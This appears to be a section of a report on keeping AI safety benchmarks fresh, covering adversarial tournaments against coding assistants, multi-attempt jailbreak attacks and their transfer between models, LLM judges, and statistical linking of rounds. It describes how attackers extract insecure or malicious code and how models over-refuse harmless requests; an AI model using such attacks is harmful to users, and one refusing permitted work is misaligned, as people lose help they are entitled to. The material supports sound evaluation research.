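Amazon's competition did include the update. Five university teams built bots that attacked coding assistants, and five others defended an 8-billion-parameter coding model that Amazon supplied. The attackers tried to obtain insecure code, malicious code or detailed help with cyberattacks. In each of four tournaments, every attack bot held 200 conversations of up to five exchanges with every defence bot. Of the 20,000 conversations across the four tournaments, 19,683 ran to completion. Both sides received the graded conversations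 and could improve their systems before the next tournament.

The teams' rankings changed considerably between tournaments, especially among attackers. Goyal and colleagues think this was partly because a successful team revealed its best attacks, which defenders then learned to block. Repeated rounds are meant to work this way, but this also gives attackers a reason to save their best ideas for the end. Goyal and colleagues suggest basing the final ranking on all the tournaments.

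Grading took two steps. If an automatic code analyser found a vulnerability in the defender's code, the attacker won. Otherwise, three people with cybersecurity experience voted on whether the defender had helped with something malicious. This second judgement was hard. Of the 3,900 conversations put to a vote, the attacker won 593, but only 224 of those wins were unanimous. Agreement between voters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.385, far below the level in Adversarial NLI, though Adversarial NLI had already dropped disputed items.

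The grading may have influenced what attackers did. Only 9,942 of the conversations had no code that the analyser flagged as vulnerable, so about half apparently did. Attackers found insecure code easier to obtain than malicious help and concentrated on it in the later tournaments. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the analyser can flag safe code, so some of the attacks counted as successful may have failed. They recommend scoring attackers with the harmonic mean of their success rates across types of attack, which would penalise a team that ignored one type.

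The main purpose was to produce training data. After the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on suitable conversations, the share of its code that was secure rose from 72.6% to 86.0% on one outside test, and the share of malicious requests it refused rose from 57.1% to 73.9% on another. These results don't show whether a fresh tournament would make a better safety test than a stored one, or whether the trained model also refused more harmless requests.

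### LiveSecBench's dated releases

LiveSecBench keeps its questions private and replaces some of them in dated releases. The 15 December 2025 release has 852 questions in five areas: public safety, fairness and bias, privacy, truthfulness, and mental health. Its makers start from prompts collected through community feedback and public incidents. A language model identifies the harmful aim of each prompt and writes new variants, changing details such as the setting or the victim. An AI judge keeps the variants that make a target model fail, and people audit these before any are added to the test.

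People therefore check machine-written items, which makes frequent releases easier. But the test set can cover new kinds of harm only if they appear in the collected prompts or the model's variations. The human audit is the main safeguard against the 852 questions repeating a much smaller number of ideas.

Li and colleagues also remove questions that most mainstream models can reliably handle. This keeps the test difficult, but organisers can no longer use those questions to see whether a new model fails at something earlier models had learned. They could keep a sample of the removed questions to check for this.

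The December release ranked 57 models with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each model gains or loses points in head-to-head comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged every comparison, and people agreed with it on 98.5% of 200 sampled results. That is reassuring, although DeepSeek-V3.2 was also one of the ranked models and came eighth. Elo ratings only compare models with each other, so a buyer could not tell from them whether the top model still gives many unsafe answers.

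Developers of the ranked models can request detailed reports, but nothing links their updates to the release dates. The next release, planned for March 2026, was to add image generation and agents.

### Does AILuminate replace its hidden prompts?

AILuminate has reserve prompts for rotation, but in April 2026 MLCommons was still developing a system for using them routinely. MLCommons (2026) describes a plan to retire prompts based on measured evidence, for example when nearly every model passes them or when they no longer separate safer models from less safe ones. Whenever prompts are added or removed, the system is meant to recheck the balance across the 12 hazards and order new prompts to fill any gaps. The first parts of the system were due in 2026. The announcement does not report that any hidden prompts had been replaced under this plan.

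Contracted suppliers wrote the first prompts. Under the plan, volunteers from member organisations, authenticated members of the public and hired specialists would also write prompts after passing a qualification process. Each prompt would carry a record of who wrote it, when and why, similar to the annotator ID that makes drift traceable in classifier rounds.

Secret prompts can still become less useful as a test if developers can score models on them repeatedly. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can take an online practice test that uses a random half of the "full benchmark prompt set" and closely predicts the official result. If this means half of the official prompts, a developer could score successive versions of a model on them without seeing them. The risk is smaller if it means half of all 24,000 prompts, because the practice test may then contain only the practice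 half.

A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt an evaluator sends, so a hidden test set can leak during testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google, MLCommons and other organisations tested a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure computing environment. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. This setup protects against leaks during a test, but the prompts still need replacing as models and threats change.

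### Automated graders

A large round produces too many replies for people to grade them all, so organisers usually have a language model do most of the grading. These model judges are not always consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that the same judge was 86% consistent when it repeated a decision at a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness, and that different judges agreed 76% of the time.

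In a large test, disagreement between judges matters much more than a single judge's inconsistency. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average AILuminate score, while random variation between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of items, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of a judge who is consistently strict. Organisers who replace the judge between rounds should have the new one regrade stored replies from the previous round, just as they would relabel old items after changing the guidelines.

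High agreement between judges can also be misleading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often agreed because they gave nearly every reply the same label, such as "safe". They agreed less on safety and cultural sensitivity than on more clear-cut questions.

Like disputed labels, a judge's false alarms matter most when the target model rarely gives unsafe replies. If 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the judge catches them all but also flags 5% of the safe ones, it will report about 98 failures, nearly half of them false. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that their AI judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. Human raters agreed with one another more than the researchers had expected, which suggests that people could have corrected many of these errors.

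A judge should also be independent of the system it grades. Xu and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot graded by its own safety filter will look perfect, because the filter has already removed everything it would flag. They therefore used human judges.

As in classifier rounds, people should check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures. MLCommons plans to have qualified reviewers check cases where its evaluator has low confidence. This is a sensible use of their time, but it won't catch mistakes the evaluator makes with high confidence.

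### Single attempts and adaptive attacks

An attacker who can learn from a model's replies is much more dangerous than one who gets a single attempt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had AI attackers try to make other models break the rules of 21 simulated tasks. An attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see the earlier replies, while the defending model started afresh each time. Each of three attackers faced each of three defenders five times on every task, for a total of 945 contests.

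| Defending model | Success on the first attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Attackers with 15 attempts would succeed more often than attackers with one even if they learned nothing along the way, so Jain and colleagues ran a separate comparison on three of the tasks, in which every attacker had 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't see them succeeded in none. On these tasks, learning from the replies explains the difference.

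The attacking model wrote each first attempt during the contest rather than taking it from a fixed, published collection, so the 0% to 1% measures attacks made without feedback, not how well old test items work. The researchers had also revised the tasks so that successes could emerge over several attempts, which may have kept the first-attempt rate low. Stored attacks can do far better if organisers select ones that have already worked, as the 20% to 60% on ART shows.

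Jain and colleagues also tested stored attacks by replaying the input sequence from each of 62 successful contests three times against every defender. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 11.8% of trials against the other two. Stored attacks are therefore biased against the model they first beat, as they were in the 2019 classifier rounds. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

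Results also depend on whether the defender can see earlier exchanges. In another comparison, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of contests when it could and 57.4% when it started afresh each time. Organisers should use a defender without memory if the threat is someone who opens a new chat after every refusal, and one with memory if the threat is someone who keeps arguing in the same chat.

The attackers here were AI models, which sometimes refuse to write an attack, so people may find failures that these models would not. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so even the higher figures are a lower limit for an attacker who makes more attempts.

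It seems best to treat a live round and a stored set as separate measurements when refreshing a safety test. A live round shows what attackers can achieve against the current model, but no two models face exactly the same inputs. A stored set gives every model the same inputs, but attackers no longer adapt them to the model being tested.

### Models that change during a round

A developer can update a hosted model, its default settings or its surrounding filters without telling the organisers. If the fooling rate falls halfway through a round, it may only be because the system has changed. Jain and colleagues note that such changes limit how well others can reproduce their results, and they archived the transcripts so that others can replay the same inputs.

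If a developer offers a fixed version of the model, organisers should use it. They should also store the version name, date, settings and full transcript for every attempt. To detect unannounced changes to the model, they can send the same inputs at the start and end of a round.

One failed replay is weak evidence that the model has changed, since even the original target resisted about a third of the replays in *Adaptive Adversaries*. If 60 stored attacks worked 67% of the time at the start of a round and 50% at the end, the difference could still be due to chance. Sending each attack several times, or using a few hundred attacks, would give a clearer answer. If the model has changed, the organisers should report results from before and after the change separately.

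### Harmless requests that the model refuses

A chat model can pass any test of harmful requests by refusing everything. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Their benchmark sends the same harmful requests to a model twice, once plainly and once rewritten with known jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals). With the jailbreaks, the share of unsafe replies across eight models rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, though it fell for three of them.

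Those three may have been robust, but they may also have misinterpreted the rewritten requests or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like an attack, including harmless requests. Organisers could check for this by rewriting harmless requests in the same way and counting how many the model refuses.

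Amazon's tournament made refusing too much expensive. Defence teams also took fixed tests of ordinary coding and harmless security questions, and their score was:

score = share of attacks resisted × (usefulness / 100)⁴

Usefulness is measured relative to the original model and capped at 100. A team that resisted 95% of attacks but kept only 90% of the model's usefulness would score 62, while a team that resisted 80% and lost no usefulness would score 80. Raising usefulness to the fourth power penalizes losses heavily, which suits a competition, but a safety test should still report attack resistance and usefulness separately.

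Jain and colleagues report a similar check from an open competition that used some of their tasks. The median team's defender gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary requests on the first try. The check would expose a defender that refuses nearly everything, but ordinary requests are easier to recognise as harmless than the ones the guard models failed on in OR-Bench, which were harmless but sounded harmful.

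Few of those borderline requests will turn up unless someone looks for them, and none of the projects in this section asked its attackers to do so. Organisers could split the task as in a classifier round, so that some annotators succeed by writing a request that the policy allows but the model refuses. Validators would confirm that the policy allows it, and the grader would have to distinguish a full answer from a partial one or a polite evasion. With an agent, abandoning a permitted task would also count as a failure. For instance, the medical clerk in the 2025 contest was allowed to explain what a prescribed medicine is generally for, so an annotator could look for an innocent question about a medicine that the clerk refuses to answer.

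## Comparing models when the test keeps changing

After several rounds, organisers will want to know whether newer models are safer than older ones. They can't tell this directly from scores on different rounds. If a model scores lower on a new round, it may have become worse, but the items may also be harder or written by different people. Annotators may also have found many of the items by looking for this particular model's failures.

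Suppose annotators wrote round 1 against an old model, B, and round 2 against model A. Nobody has ever attacked model C. Model A handles 90% of the round 1 items correctly and 62% of the round 2 items, while C handles 88% and 75%. (These numbers are invented, as are all later figures for these models.)

C lost 13 points between the rounds. If round 2 is harder by the same amount for every model, 13 of A's 28 lost points come from that added difficulty, including any effect of a change in annotators. The other 15 points are specific to A and have two likely causes. A may have overfitted to round 1, so that its 90 was too high. The annotators also selected the round 2 examples against A, so its 62 is too low for a fair comparison with C. The two scores alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

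### Evidence from filtered test sets

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of selection. It covers only test data and mostly examines a cheap alternative to adversarial writing, in which a program removes examples from an existing test set if they are easy for a chosen model, which the researchers call the adversary.

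They filtered four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The filtering program, AFLite, works as follows:

1. It uses a partly trained version of the adversary to convert every example into a list of numbers.
2. It trains 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training data.
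3. It removes every test example that at least 75% of the classifiers label correctly.
4. It repeats the last two steps until there is little left to remove.

Phang and colleagues filtered test sets using 18 different models as adversaries, then tested fully trained versions of all 18 on each filtered set. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left by the strongest adversary, where guessing would give about 33%.

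The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. With strong adversaries, the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few items could move a model several places. On the two commonsense sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

Models did especially badly when they were built from the same pretrained model as the adversary. They typically fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which had few or no places to lose. None rose, whereas random reshuffling would have moved some of them up, so chance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

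Filtering also raised the proportion of disputed labels. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example, and their average agreement was about 88% on the full sets but 73% on the examples left by the strongest adversary. Comparisons between models therefore depended on the labels that people disputed most. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

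### Thinner evidence on human-written rounds

Phang and colleagues also ran a smaller check on examples that people had written to fool a model. They trained models on ordinary inference data and tested them on Adversarial NLI. About half of the models scored at chance on round 1, and nearly all did on rounds 2 and 3, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the base of the target models in rounds 2 and 3, scored well below chance on both. Results on the reading questions from *Beat the AI* were broadly similar, and questions written to fool stronger target models were harder for all models.

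The RoBERTa-Large model tested was not one of the original targets, which were several versions trained on more data, including the earlier rounds. The disadvantage therefore seems to have carried over to another model with the same base. In a safety test, A's successor might also be at a disadvantage on round 2, even if no annotator had ever attacked it.

However, only two of the tested models shared a base with a target, and Phang and colleagues say they can't draw strong conclusions from so few cases. There is strong evidence that filtering can change the order of models in a ranking. There is also good reason to expect human-written rounds to put the target at a disadvantage, since the zeros in the 2019 dialogue study followed directly from the rule for success. There is little evidence on whether these rounds also change the order of the other models.

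The finding about disputed labels may not apply to human-written rounds either, because validators in those rounds can reject a doubtful example, while a filter can only choose among existing ones. All of these experiments used small classifiers. The closest recent evidence on agents comes from *Adaptive Adversaries*, where stored attacks worked far more often on the model they had first succeeded against than on other models.

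### Replies from the Dynabench researchers

Kiela and colleagues expected objections about comparability, and one of their replies was to test models on every round and on any good static test, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. This would expose a model that had fixed its newest weaknesses but regained old ones. It would not remove the effect of selection, and extra weight on recent rounds can make that effect larger. With equal weights, A averages 76 and C 81.5. If round 2 counts double, A averages 71.3 and C 79.3, so the gap grows from 5.5 points to 8. Adding a round also changes what the average measures, so if organisers have added one since last year, last year's average isn't comparable with this year's.

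They also recommended attacking several models with different designs, and the fourth round of inference data on Dynabench used two. This should make a round less dependent on one model's quirks, but it spreads the handicap across the attacked models instead of removing it. If annotators attack the three best models, the fourth-best may score highest. Kiela and colleagues accept that nobody can account for future models, but they assume that a varied group of reasonably good models is a fair approximation.

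They did not yet see dependence on the target as a serious problem, because results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. The later check by Phang and colleagues supports this only in part. Most models scored alike, but they were all near chance, which left little room for differences, and the model built on the same base as the targets stood out.

Their remaining reply was that researchers already accept changing tests. In WMT, a regular machine translation competition, everyone accepts that scores on the 2016 data can't be compared with scores on the 2014 data. That is fine for a competition, where all the entrants are scored on the same test. But a company deciding whether to replace last year's model has to compare the old and new models by running both on the same items.

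### Running old models on new rounds

Dynabench soon offered a way to do this. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an addition to the platform that let developers upload a model itself, not just its answers. The platform could then run any stored model on a new round, or score it with a new metric, using the same data and computing resources for every model. Preparing a simple sentiment model for upload took about ten lines of code.

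Dynaboard could fill in the missing scores, but it could not correct for rounds having been written against particular models. Its inference ranking included all three rounds of Adversarial NLI and weighted all datasets equally by default. DeBERTa scored 69.5 and RoBERTa 69.1, a gap too small to interpret given that annotators had written two of the rounds against RoBERTa models.

Dynaboard's main score, the Dynascore, is also unsuitable for comparisons over time. It combined performance with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and the platform set the exchange rates between them based on the models already on the leaderboard. A model's Dynascore could therefore change when someone uploaded another model, although its underlying accuracy or F1 was unaffected.

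The larger obstacle today is that many leading models run only on their developers' servers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that a provider may retire older versions, which can make earlier results impossible to reproduce. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, a provider restricted the researchers' access to Claude Sonnet 4.

Organisers can regrade a retired model's stored replies, but they can't get its replies to new prompts. They therefore have to collect whatever they need for later comparisons while the model is still available.

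### Separating overfitting from selection

Three additions to the test would help to explain A's 15 unexplained points:

- An anchor set, whose items stay secret and unchanged across rounds.
- Fresh untargeted items, which the round 2 annotators write in the same weeks and under the same guidelines, but without seeing any model's responses.
- A panel of reference models, which take every round and never change.

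The table adds invented results for the first two.

| Items (all scores invented) | Model A | Model C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, written against B | 90 | 88 | +2 |
| Round 2, written against A | 62 | 75 | −13 |
| Fresh untargeted items | 80 | 84 | −4 |
| Anchor set, tested during round 1 | 82 | 86 | −4 |
| Anchor set, tested during round 2 | 82 | 86 | −4 |

The anchor scores did not change, so there is no sign that either model got worse. If A's anchor score had fallen to 75 while C's stayed at 86, the likely explanation would be an unannounced change to A. If both had fallen, the organisers should first check the grader.

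On the fresh items, which nobody selected against either model, A is 4 points behind C. Round 1, where A led by 2 points, therefore favoured A by about 6 points, probably because of overfitting. Round 2, where A trailed by 13 points, put A at a disadvantage of about 9 points, probably because of selection. Together these account for the 15-point difference between the rounds. The anchor set also shows a 4-point gap, which supports this estimate.

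This calculation assumes that C did not overfit to round 1. The panel can help check this if its models finished training before round 1 existed. Suppose five such models lose 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16 points between the rounds. The average is 13, so C's loss looks normal and A's 28 is far outside the range. If the panel had lost only 8 points on average, about 5 of C's 13 points might also be due to overfitting. This check is rough because hard items may affect older models differently.

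Fresh untargeted items can also skew the comparison, because people who aren't trying to fool a model tend to write more obvious items, as they did in the dialogue study, and A may be relatively good or bad at those. Some annotators could instead attack an unrelated model, which should produce difficult items that nobody selected for fooling A or C. Another option is to spend equal effort attacking A and C, then compare A's score on the items written against C with C's score on the items written against A.

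The 9 points that come from selection still reflect real failures, which A's developer should fix. But those points are not fair evidence that C is safer, because nobody looked equally hard for C's failures.

The estimates also need many items. With 500 items in each set and independent errors, the 6-point estimate of overfitting has a standard error of about 3 points, which falls to about 1.6 with 2,000 items. Models often fail on the same items, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

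### Choosing and protecting anchors

An anchor set lets us compare models that never took the same round. Suppose A's developer retires A before round 3, and a new model, E, scores 85 on the anchors, where A scored 82. This 3-point difference doesn't depend on how hard round 3 is. With 400 anchors, however, its standard error would be about 2.6 points, so E might be no better than A.

Anchors should include harmful and harmless inputs of varied difficulty, and organisers should not treat a current model's failure on an input as a reason to pick it. If the anchors are all easy, they soon stop separating models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found this in HELM Safety, a suite of published safety tests. On three of the four datasets they considered as measures of refusing harmful requests, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, and almost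 every model passed almost every item.

Anchors can leak to developers who host their own models, so organisers can replace a few in each round and use the rest to link the old set to the new. They should first run the replacements on models that have also been tested on the old set.

The anchors can also reveal a change in the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) replaced three open-weight judges with newer versions and had both versions score the same machine learning proposals. One newer judge was clearly more lenient. Another looked stricter, though less clearly on real proposals than on specially constructed ones. The third was only slightly more lenient on average, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selection of top proposals changed.

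*LLM Judges as Raters* likewise found that severity changed after all five updates it tested, with no consistent direction even within one company's models. Adding a constant to the new scores therefore doesn't reliably correct them. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new judge on anchors first, which took about 200 calls in their design. For a safety test, these anchors should be stored replies whose labels people have confirmed.

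### Putting different rounds on one scale

Subtracting percentages, as in the example, works poorly near 0% or 100%, where a large change in difficulty may move a score by only a few points. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, avoids this by placing models and items on a common scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a model passes an item is:

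P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. A model has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if its ability is one logit higher, and 88% if it is two logits higher. If all the items within a round are equally hard, C's scores imply that round 2 is 0.89 logits harder than round 1. A's expected score on round 2 is then 79% rather than 77%, so its unexplained loss is 17 points rather than 15.

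More detailed versions also estimate each item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such a version to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Unlike plain pass rates, ability estimates stay on the same scale when models answer different items, as long as the organisers have already placed those items on it.

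Rounds can be linked by items that appear in more than one of them. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes this for the two versions of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which share a benchmark. Rounds can also be linked by testing the same models in each. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answered every group of items. This is rarely feasible with human test-takers, but a model with fixed weights can be tested any number of times without learning or fatigue affecting its answers.

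*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) has the closest design to an anchor set and reference panel for safety. Wang, Yu and Zhang ran nine open-weight models 40 times on every item and kept items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 293 anchors for refusing harmful requests and 299 for answering harmless ones, on separate scales. They estimated each anchor's difficulty and then held it fixed. They placed new models by running them on the anchors, and new items by running the nine reference models on them, with those models' abilities also held fixed.

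The scale for harmful requests was fairly stable. When the researchers removed one reference model at a time and refitted the rest, the removed model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.034 logits, which is less than one percentage point. Estimates for individual items moved more, shifting by over 0.44 logits in 5% of cases, so conclusions about single items are less reliable than those about models.

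The panel became outdated quickly, though. Three of five new models were better at refusing harmful requests than any model on the panel. One of them, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of 3.6, while the panel ranged from −0.8 to 1.1. It passed nearly all the anchors, and a shorter adaptive test put its ability at 4.9. After Wang and colleagues added 47 items close to Falcon's level, the estimate based on all the items was 3.3. A safety panel therefore needs new models as models improve, and the new ones should take the same tests as the old ones before any old ones are removed.

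Wang and colleagues mostly used AI to combine existing prompts with tricks that make them harder, so their results don't show how well the method works on human-written rounds. In an adversarial round, if A's answers help to set the difficulty of items that annotators chose because A failed them, the items will look harder than they are. Organisers should therefore estimate difficulty from models that nobody attacked, and leave round 2 out when estimating A's ability.

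### How many reference models are enough

Wang and colleagues got a usable scale with nine models, but other studies suggest using many more. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues linked capability benchmarks added one at a time, holding the parameters of earlier anchors fixed. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On one of their two collections of benchmarks, the predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100.

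The difference probably comes from the statistical model. Habba and colleagues estimated several properties of every item, while Wang and colleagues estimated only difficulty and had 40 replies from each model. A safety team with ten reference models should therefore estimate only difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give another reason for caution, because on one benchmark the items with the highest discrimination in one half of their models kept only 28% of it in the other half until the researchers added constraints to the fit.

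Choosing items at random can also work well. With 100 randomly chosen items per dataset, Habba and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results on the less stable collection, compared with 0.94 for their own method. Using only the most discriminating items as anchors gave much larger errors than using anchors spread over the whole range of difficulty.

Organisers who have only total scores can still link whole tests through the models that took more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 38 capability benchmarks and 179 models. They think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them. A new adversarial round could have the same problem if nearly every reference model fails it.

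### When one safety scale isn't enough

All of these methods work best when the items measure the same thing. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so performance on the two kinds of test was negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77). On a single scale, a model's strength on one kind would partly cancel out its weakness on the other, and a round with more harmless items could change the ranking even if no model had changed. Harmful and harmless inputs therefore need separate scales as well as separate scores.

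Even harmful requests may not fit one scale. Stewart and colleagues examined 81 models' results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They predicted missing results better with three scales than with any single scale. The three scales covered direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. If round 2 has more requests of one kind than round 1, a model's score could drop because the mix changed.

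Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning, which occurs when models of equal overall ability but from different groups have different chances of passing an item. This is close to a formal test for selection against A. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found a handful of such items. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched models on ability at the relevant kind of request instead of overall ability.

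The same could happen with A and C. What looks like selection might partly be a broad weakness in one kind of harm that round 2 happens to emphasise. Organisers could check by comparing A and C on fresh, untargeted items about that kind of harm. A formal test would be difficult, since the results were uncertain even with 21 and 11 models, and most organisers will have only a few versions of A.

Where organisers have no link between rounds, they should not put the scores on one trend line. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running some of the same systems on both versions of a revised benchmark, or otherwise treating the versions as separate. If past rounds have no anchors and none of their models are still available to run, organisers can only treat them as separate. Organisers of a new series can avoid this by choosing the anchors and the panel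 before round 1.

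## Testing whether new rounds resist overfitting

A fresh round helps against all three causes of overfitting, but to different degrees, and each problem can return afterwards.

| Cause of overfitting | What a fresh round does | What brings the problem back |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | Rules it out for models that finished training before the round | Publishing the round or training on it |
| Training on similar data | Reduces it if annotators find new ideas | Training on the round, because the same ideas tend to recur in the next one |
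| Repeated scoring | Rules it out for the first version scored | Scoring more versions on the same round |

In the standard loop, developers train the next model on each round of examples, so each round gives only one clean measurement.

Organisers could measure how quickly models overfit to a round by splitting it at random, publishing one half and keeping the other secret. If models trained afterwards scored higher on the published half, the gap would show the effect of publication, because the split was random. The gap would understate the overfitting, though, because training on the published half would also raise scores on the secret half. Results of this kind are hard to find for safety tests.

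Most of the available evidence comes from studies of training, but it is relevant to testing because it shows what models learn from adversarial items. If training on one round helps only with other rounds of the same kind, developers can raise their scores without making models much safer in ordinary use. A higher score is more likely to reflect real progress if the benefit carries over to items that other people wrote for other purposes.

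### A randomised comparison in question answering

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized comparison of adversarial and ordinary data. In the experiment, 741 crowdworkers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. Each worker was randomly assigned to try to fool a BERT model, try to fool a newer model called ELECTRA, or write questions with no model, so differences between the groups' questions come from the task rather than the people.

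Each worker wrote five questions per passage. For the BERT comparison, the researchers took every passage on which at least one question had fooled the model and built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the second set contained the same number of questions, chosen at random from the same five whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained the same number of questions on each passage from workers who had no model to fool.

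The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer after the model was trained on each set. No worker had attacked RoBERTa.

| Test questions | Trained on successful attacks | Trained on a random sample of attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same study, questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Same study, ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
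| *Beat the AI*, questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Adversarial training data helped with adversarial questions, including those that other researchers had collected. It also helped with DROP, an outside dataset built with an adversarial method. On the last three datasets in the table, training on ordinary questions worked better. This pattern was stronger when the researchers trained BERT itself. Ordinary data then did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets, and by more than ten points on six of them.

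An evaluator could draw opposite conclusions from these scores, depending on the test set. The model trained on successful attacks looks much better than the one trained on ordinary questions when both are tested on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*, but much worse when they are tested on NewsQA. In a safety test, a model that does well on a new adversarial round could likewise have become worse on everyday inputs.

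Much of the loss came from keeping only successful attacks. On NewsQA, RoBERTa scored 10.2 points lower when trained on successful attacks than when trained on ordinary data, but only 4.5 points lower when trained on the random sample of attempts. On SQuAD, the deficit shrank from 6.4 points to 1.0. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

Wrong labels may be another reason. Validators checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a worker's entire output if at least 20% of that worker's checked questions failed. Some mislabelled questions must have remained, and they would be most common among the apparent successes. The study doesn't separate this effect from that of unusual but correctly labelled questions.

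Adding 23,100 existing questions to the training data reduced the harm. For BERT on SQuAD, the deficit from using successful attacks fell from 13.8 points to 9.4. The deficit from using the random sample of attempts was only 3.6 points.

The workers attacked models that never changed, so the study says little about repeated rounds.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* tested what happens when adversarial data collection continues for many rounds. The researchers could afford 20 rounds because they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old works of science, biography, history and fiction. Crowdworkers wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or did not. The researchers compared three ways of collecting these sentences: with no model, with a fixed target model, and with a target model retrained after every round. The three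 methods ran in parallel, and each produced 550 sentences per round before validation.

To make a test set separate from the adversarial rounds, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same paragraphs, without a model to fool. The researchers dropped 21 of these because too few crowdworkers had chosen the intended label. People labelled the remaining examples correctly 93.2% of the time.

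Ordinary data produced the most accurate models for the first four rounds. The adversarial methods then overtook it, and after 20 rounds the model trained on data written against an updated target was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was right about 79% of the time. Data written against a fixed target gave a result in between, so writing against a target helped, and updating the target helped further.

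The benefit also carried over to ALBERT, a language model that annotators had not attacked. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the fixed target and 85.8% with data from the updated target. The 2.7-point advantage of data from the updated target over ordinary data was about half as large as it was for RoBERTa, the type of model that annotators had attacked.

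This is better evidence of real learning than a high score on a held-back part of the rounds, because the specialists were different people who weren't trying to fool a model. But the improvement on the ten paragraphs didn't carry over to two outside inference tests: HANS, which catches models that rely on word overlap, and a part of MNLI with unfamiliar kinds of text. Models from all three methods did about as well on these as the starting model had before it saw any of the new data.

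The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both found that ordinary data was better after a single round, and neither found that adversarial data generally improved results on outside tests. The amount of data doesn't explain the later success of the 20-round loop, which yielded 6,911 validated examples, fewer than the 11,300 that Kaushik and colleagues used for training. More likely reasons are the repeated updates and the concentration of examples, with about 700 validated examples per passage over the 20 rounds, compared with about three per passage in the question-answering study.

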